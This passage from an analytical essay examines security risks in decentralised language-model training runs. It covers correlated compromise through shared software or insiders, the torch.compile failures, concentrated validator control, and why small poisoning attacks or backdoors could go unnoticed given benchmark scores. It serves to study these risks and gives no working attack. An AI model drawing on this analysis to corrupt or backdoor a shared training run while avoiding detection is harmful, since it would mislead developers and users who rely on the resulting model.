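The price per identity is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can compromise many participants at once through something they share. Suppose each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that 40 or more are compromised together is practically zero. If 40 of them use the same software package and it has a 1% chance of being compromised, there is a 1% chance that all 40 are compromised. The expected number of compromised participants is one in both cases, but the risk of crossing a threshold of one third is serious only in the second.

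The number f should therefore allow for the largest group of participants that shares a weakness. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that an attacker could build a large network of hacked phones through a popular app or software kit. They consider an insider at the app's maker a more plausible way to compromise 10% or more of participants. Such an insider could probably control the server too, in which case no threshold for participants would help.

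Security checks can increase the risk that one flaw affects many participants. Pluralis accepted only machines that ran its own unmodified software. This makes it harder for one participant to cheat, but a flaw in that software would affect every participant.

A shared software component can disrupt training even without an attacker. In Prime Intellect's tests, training runs at every model size collapsed in their later stages when the team used torch.compile, a common tool for speeding up programs. Jaghouar and colleagues think the cause was probably a single faulty piece of code that torch.compile generated, and they stopped using the tool. If most participants in a network had the same fault, their updates might agree with one another, and a median or Krum would treat the few correct updates as outliers.

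Pluralis-8B had a milder joint failure about two thirds of the way through training, when a large group of outside machines left at the same time. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues list an owner's decision, an outage at a hosting company and a network fault as possible causes. Any of these would mean that machines counted separately depended on the same person or supplier.

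Control can also be concentrated. In Templar-1B, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of participants whose updates counted, so an attacker might have been able to choose those participants by taking over that one machine. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Samuel Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The accusation is one side of a dispute, but if it is correct, control was spread less widely than one would infer from the number of independent participants.

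### What operators would notice

A small attack can be hard to detect because operators rarely know how good the model would otherwise have been. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service whose accuracy falls from 85% to around 80%. Without a reliable benchmark, its owner may assume that 80% is the best the model can do.

Pluralis had a better basis for comparison, because it trained a similar model on its own machines for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The open run's loss was slightly higher, which Avraham and colleagues attribute to differences between machines, incomplete averaging, and participants joining and leaving. An attack that raised the loss by a similarly small amount could have been mistaken for these effects.

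Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. A score this high means that nobody had ruined the model, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The companies that organised these runs also wrote the reports on them and have an interest in showing that open training works. Attackers may have had little reason to try, at least in some kinds of training. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which studies attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, reports a few test deployments but no active system that paid participants. Four open runs are also too few to estimate how often attacks happen. Even if outside investigators had found no attack in any of them, that would be weak evidence of safety, because if half of all such runs were attacked, all four would escape about 6% of the time.
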